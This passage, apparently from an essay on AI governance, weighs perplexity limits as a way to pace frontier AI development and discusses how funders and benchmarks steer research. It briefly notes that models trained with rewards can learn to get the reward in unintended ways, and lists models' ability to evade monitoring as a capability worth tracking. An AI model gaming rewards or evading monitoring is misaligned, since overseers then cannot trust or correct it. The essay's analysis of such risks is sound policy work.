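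*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a more extreme example. A company could train a capable model never to write the letter Z. The model would then give the first Z in the test a probability of zero, making its perplexity infinite. Anyone would notice that trick, but auditors might need to read the training code and data to catch subtler ones.

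Low perplexity can also hide an important mistake. Suppose one model gives the right token a probability of 0.99 in 99 places and 0.01 in the hundredth, which answers a question. Another gives the right token a probability of 0.9 every time. The first has a perplexity of about 1.06 and the second 1.11, so the first looks better although it is almost certain to get the answer wrong. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves more formally that perplexity may be unsuitable for choosing between models.

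Kaplan's last objection is that an agreement to limit only pretraining would steer more of companies' effort into reinforcement learning, which he says "may be a more dangerous path". A model trained with rewards can learn to get the reward in ways its developers didn't intend. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

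### Is a partial limit worth having?

Kaplan's figures are strong evidence against relying on perplexity alone, but Pachocki had not proposed that. He mentioned other measurements, and according to Larsen and colleagues he acknowledged four problems with perplexity: it is hard to compare across companies, it is hard to connect to specific dangers, it misses progress outside pretraining, and its lower limit is unknown. Kaplan also raises the first and third. The remaining dispute is over how much weight to give perplexity and what else to measure.

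Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes related figures, such as the share of AI research that AI performs and how the company divides its computing power. These measures are closer than perplexity to the dangers that worry people, but perplexity has a formula, whereas a company can define "overall capability" in many ways.

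Measuring only one stage was a problem before this dispute. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws then being drafted assumed progress came from larger pretraining, just as companies were turning to "reasoning" models. Pretraining has since started to improve quickly again, so a rule that measured only reasoning would now miss those gains.

Larsen and colleagues would still support a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance. They think it could fairly easily create a shared test set, which would make companies much easier to compare. They worry more that researchers would keep finding better training methods while the limit stopped companies from using them. Capabilities could then jump if a company broke the agreement or somebody stole the methods, so they would also limit research on pretraining methods. They also suspect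 that existing pretrained models may be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, in which case the limit would delay progress less than it seems.

The need for an outside judge seems the most important point. OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors, and each has reasons to prefer a measure that would not make it stop first. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's two essays on the subject name no outside verifier, while Kaplan's post mentions evaluators who work inside the laboratories. Without an outside verifier, a company would be measuring itself, using text that only it can see, and it would profit from staying below the limit.

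### The risk of steering wrongly

A funder may choose the wrong thing to reward, or rely on assumptions that soon stop being true, as the Orange Book and ARIA both did. The benefits agency could make a similar mistake. If system B's readable design can't get past 91% accuracy and A's design would eventually reach 99%, an early auditability requirement could end work on the better system. A strict requirement of this kind in the 1980s might have ended work on neural networks.

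Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023), in *Making Intelligence*, argue that a neutral benchmark is neither possible nor desirable, because choosing which tasks are important enough to include and what counts as doing them well depends on values. They compare benchmarks with intelligence tests. Binet and Simon designed the first intelligence test in 1905 to identify pupils with learning difficulties, but British schools later used such tests to sort children into more and less academic streams. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li also warn that a benchmark and the kind of model that does well on it can reinforce each other, which makes an early choice hard to reverse. They cite Rishi Bommasani's view that an evaluation succeeds when it changes the field in the way its makers wanted.

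This is a good answer to the view that a funder can stay neutral by scoring only accuracy, since doing so gives auditability a weight of zero in the benefits agency's formula, which also favours one kind of system. But it doesn't justify a weight of 4%, or any other. The agency would still have to defend its choice to the 3,000 extra people who get a wrong decision from system B, and it could do so only if B's auditability helped it find and correct enough of those mistakes. It can measure whether that happened after a year of use, and change the weight if it didn't.
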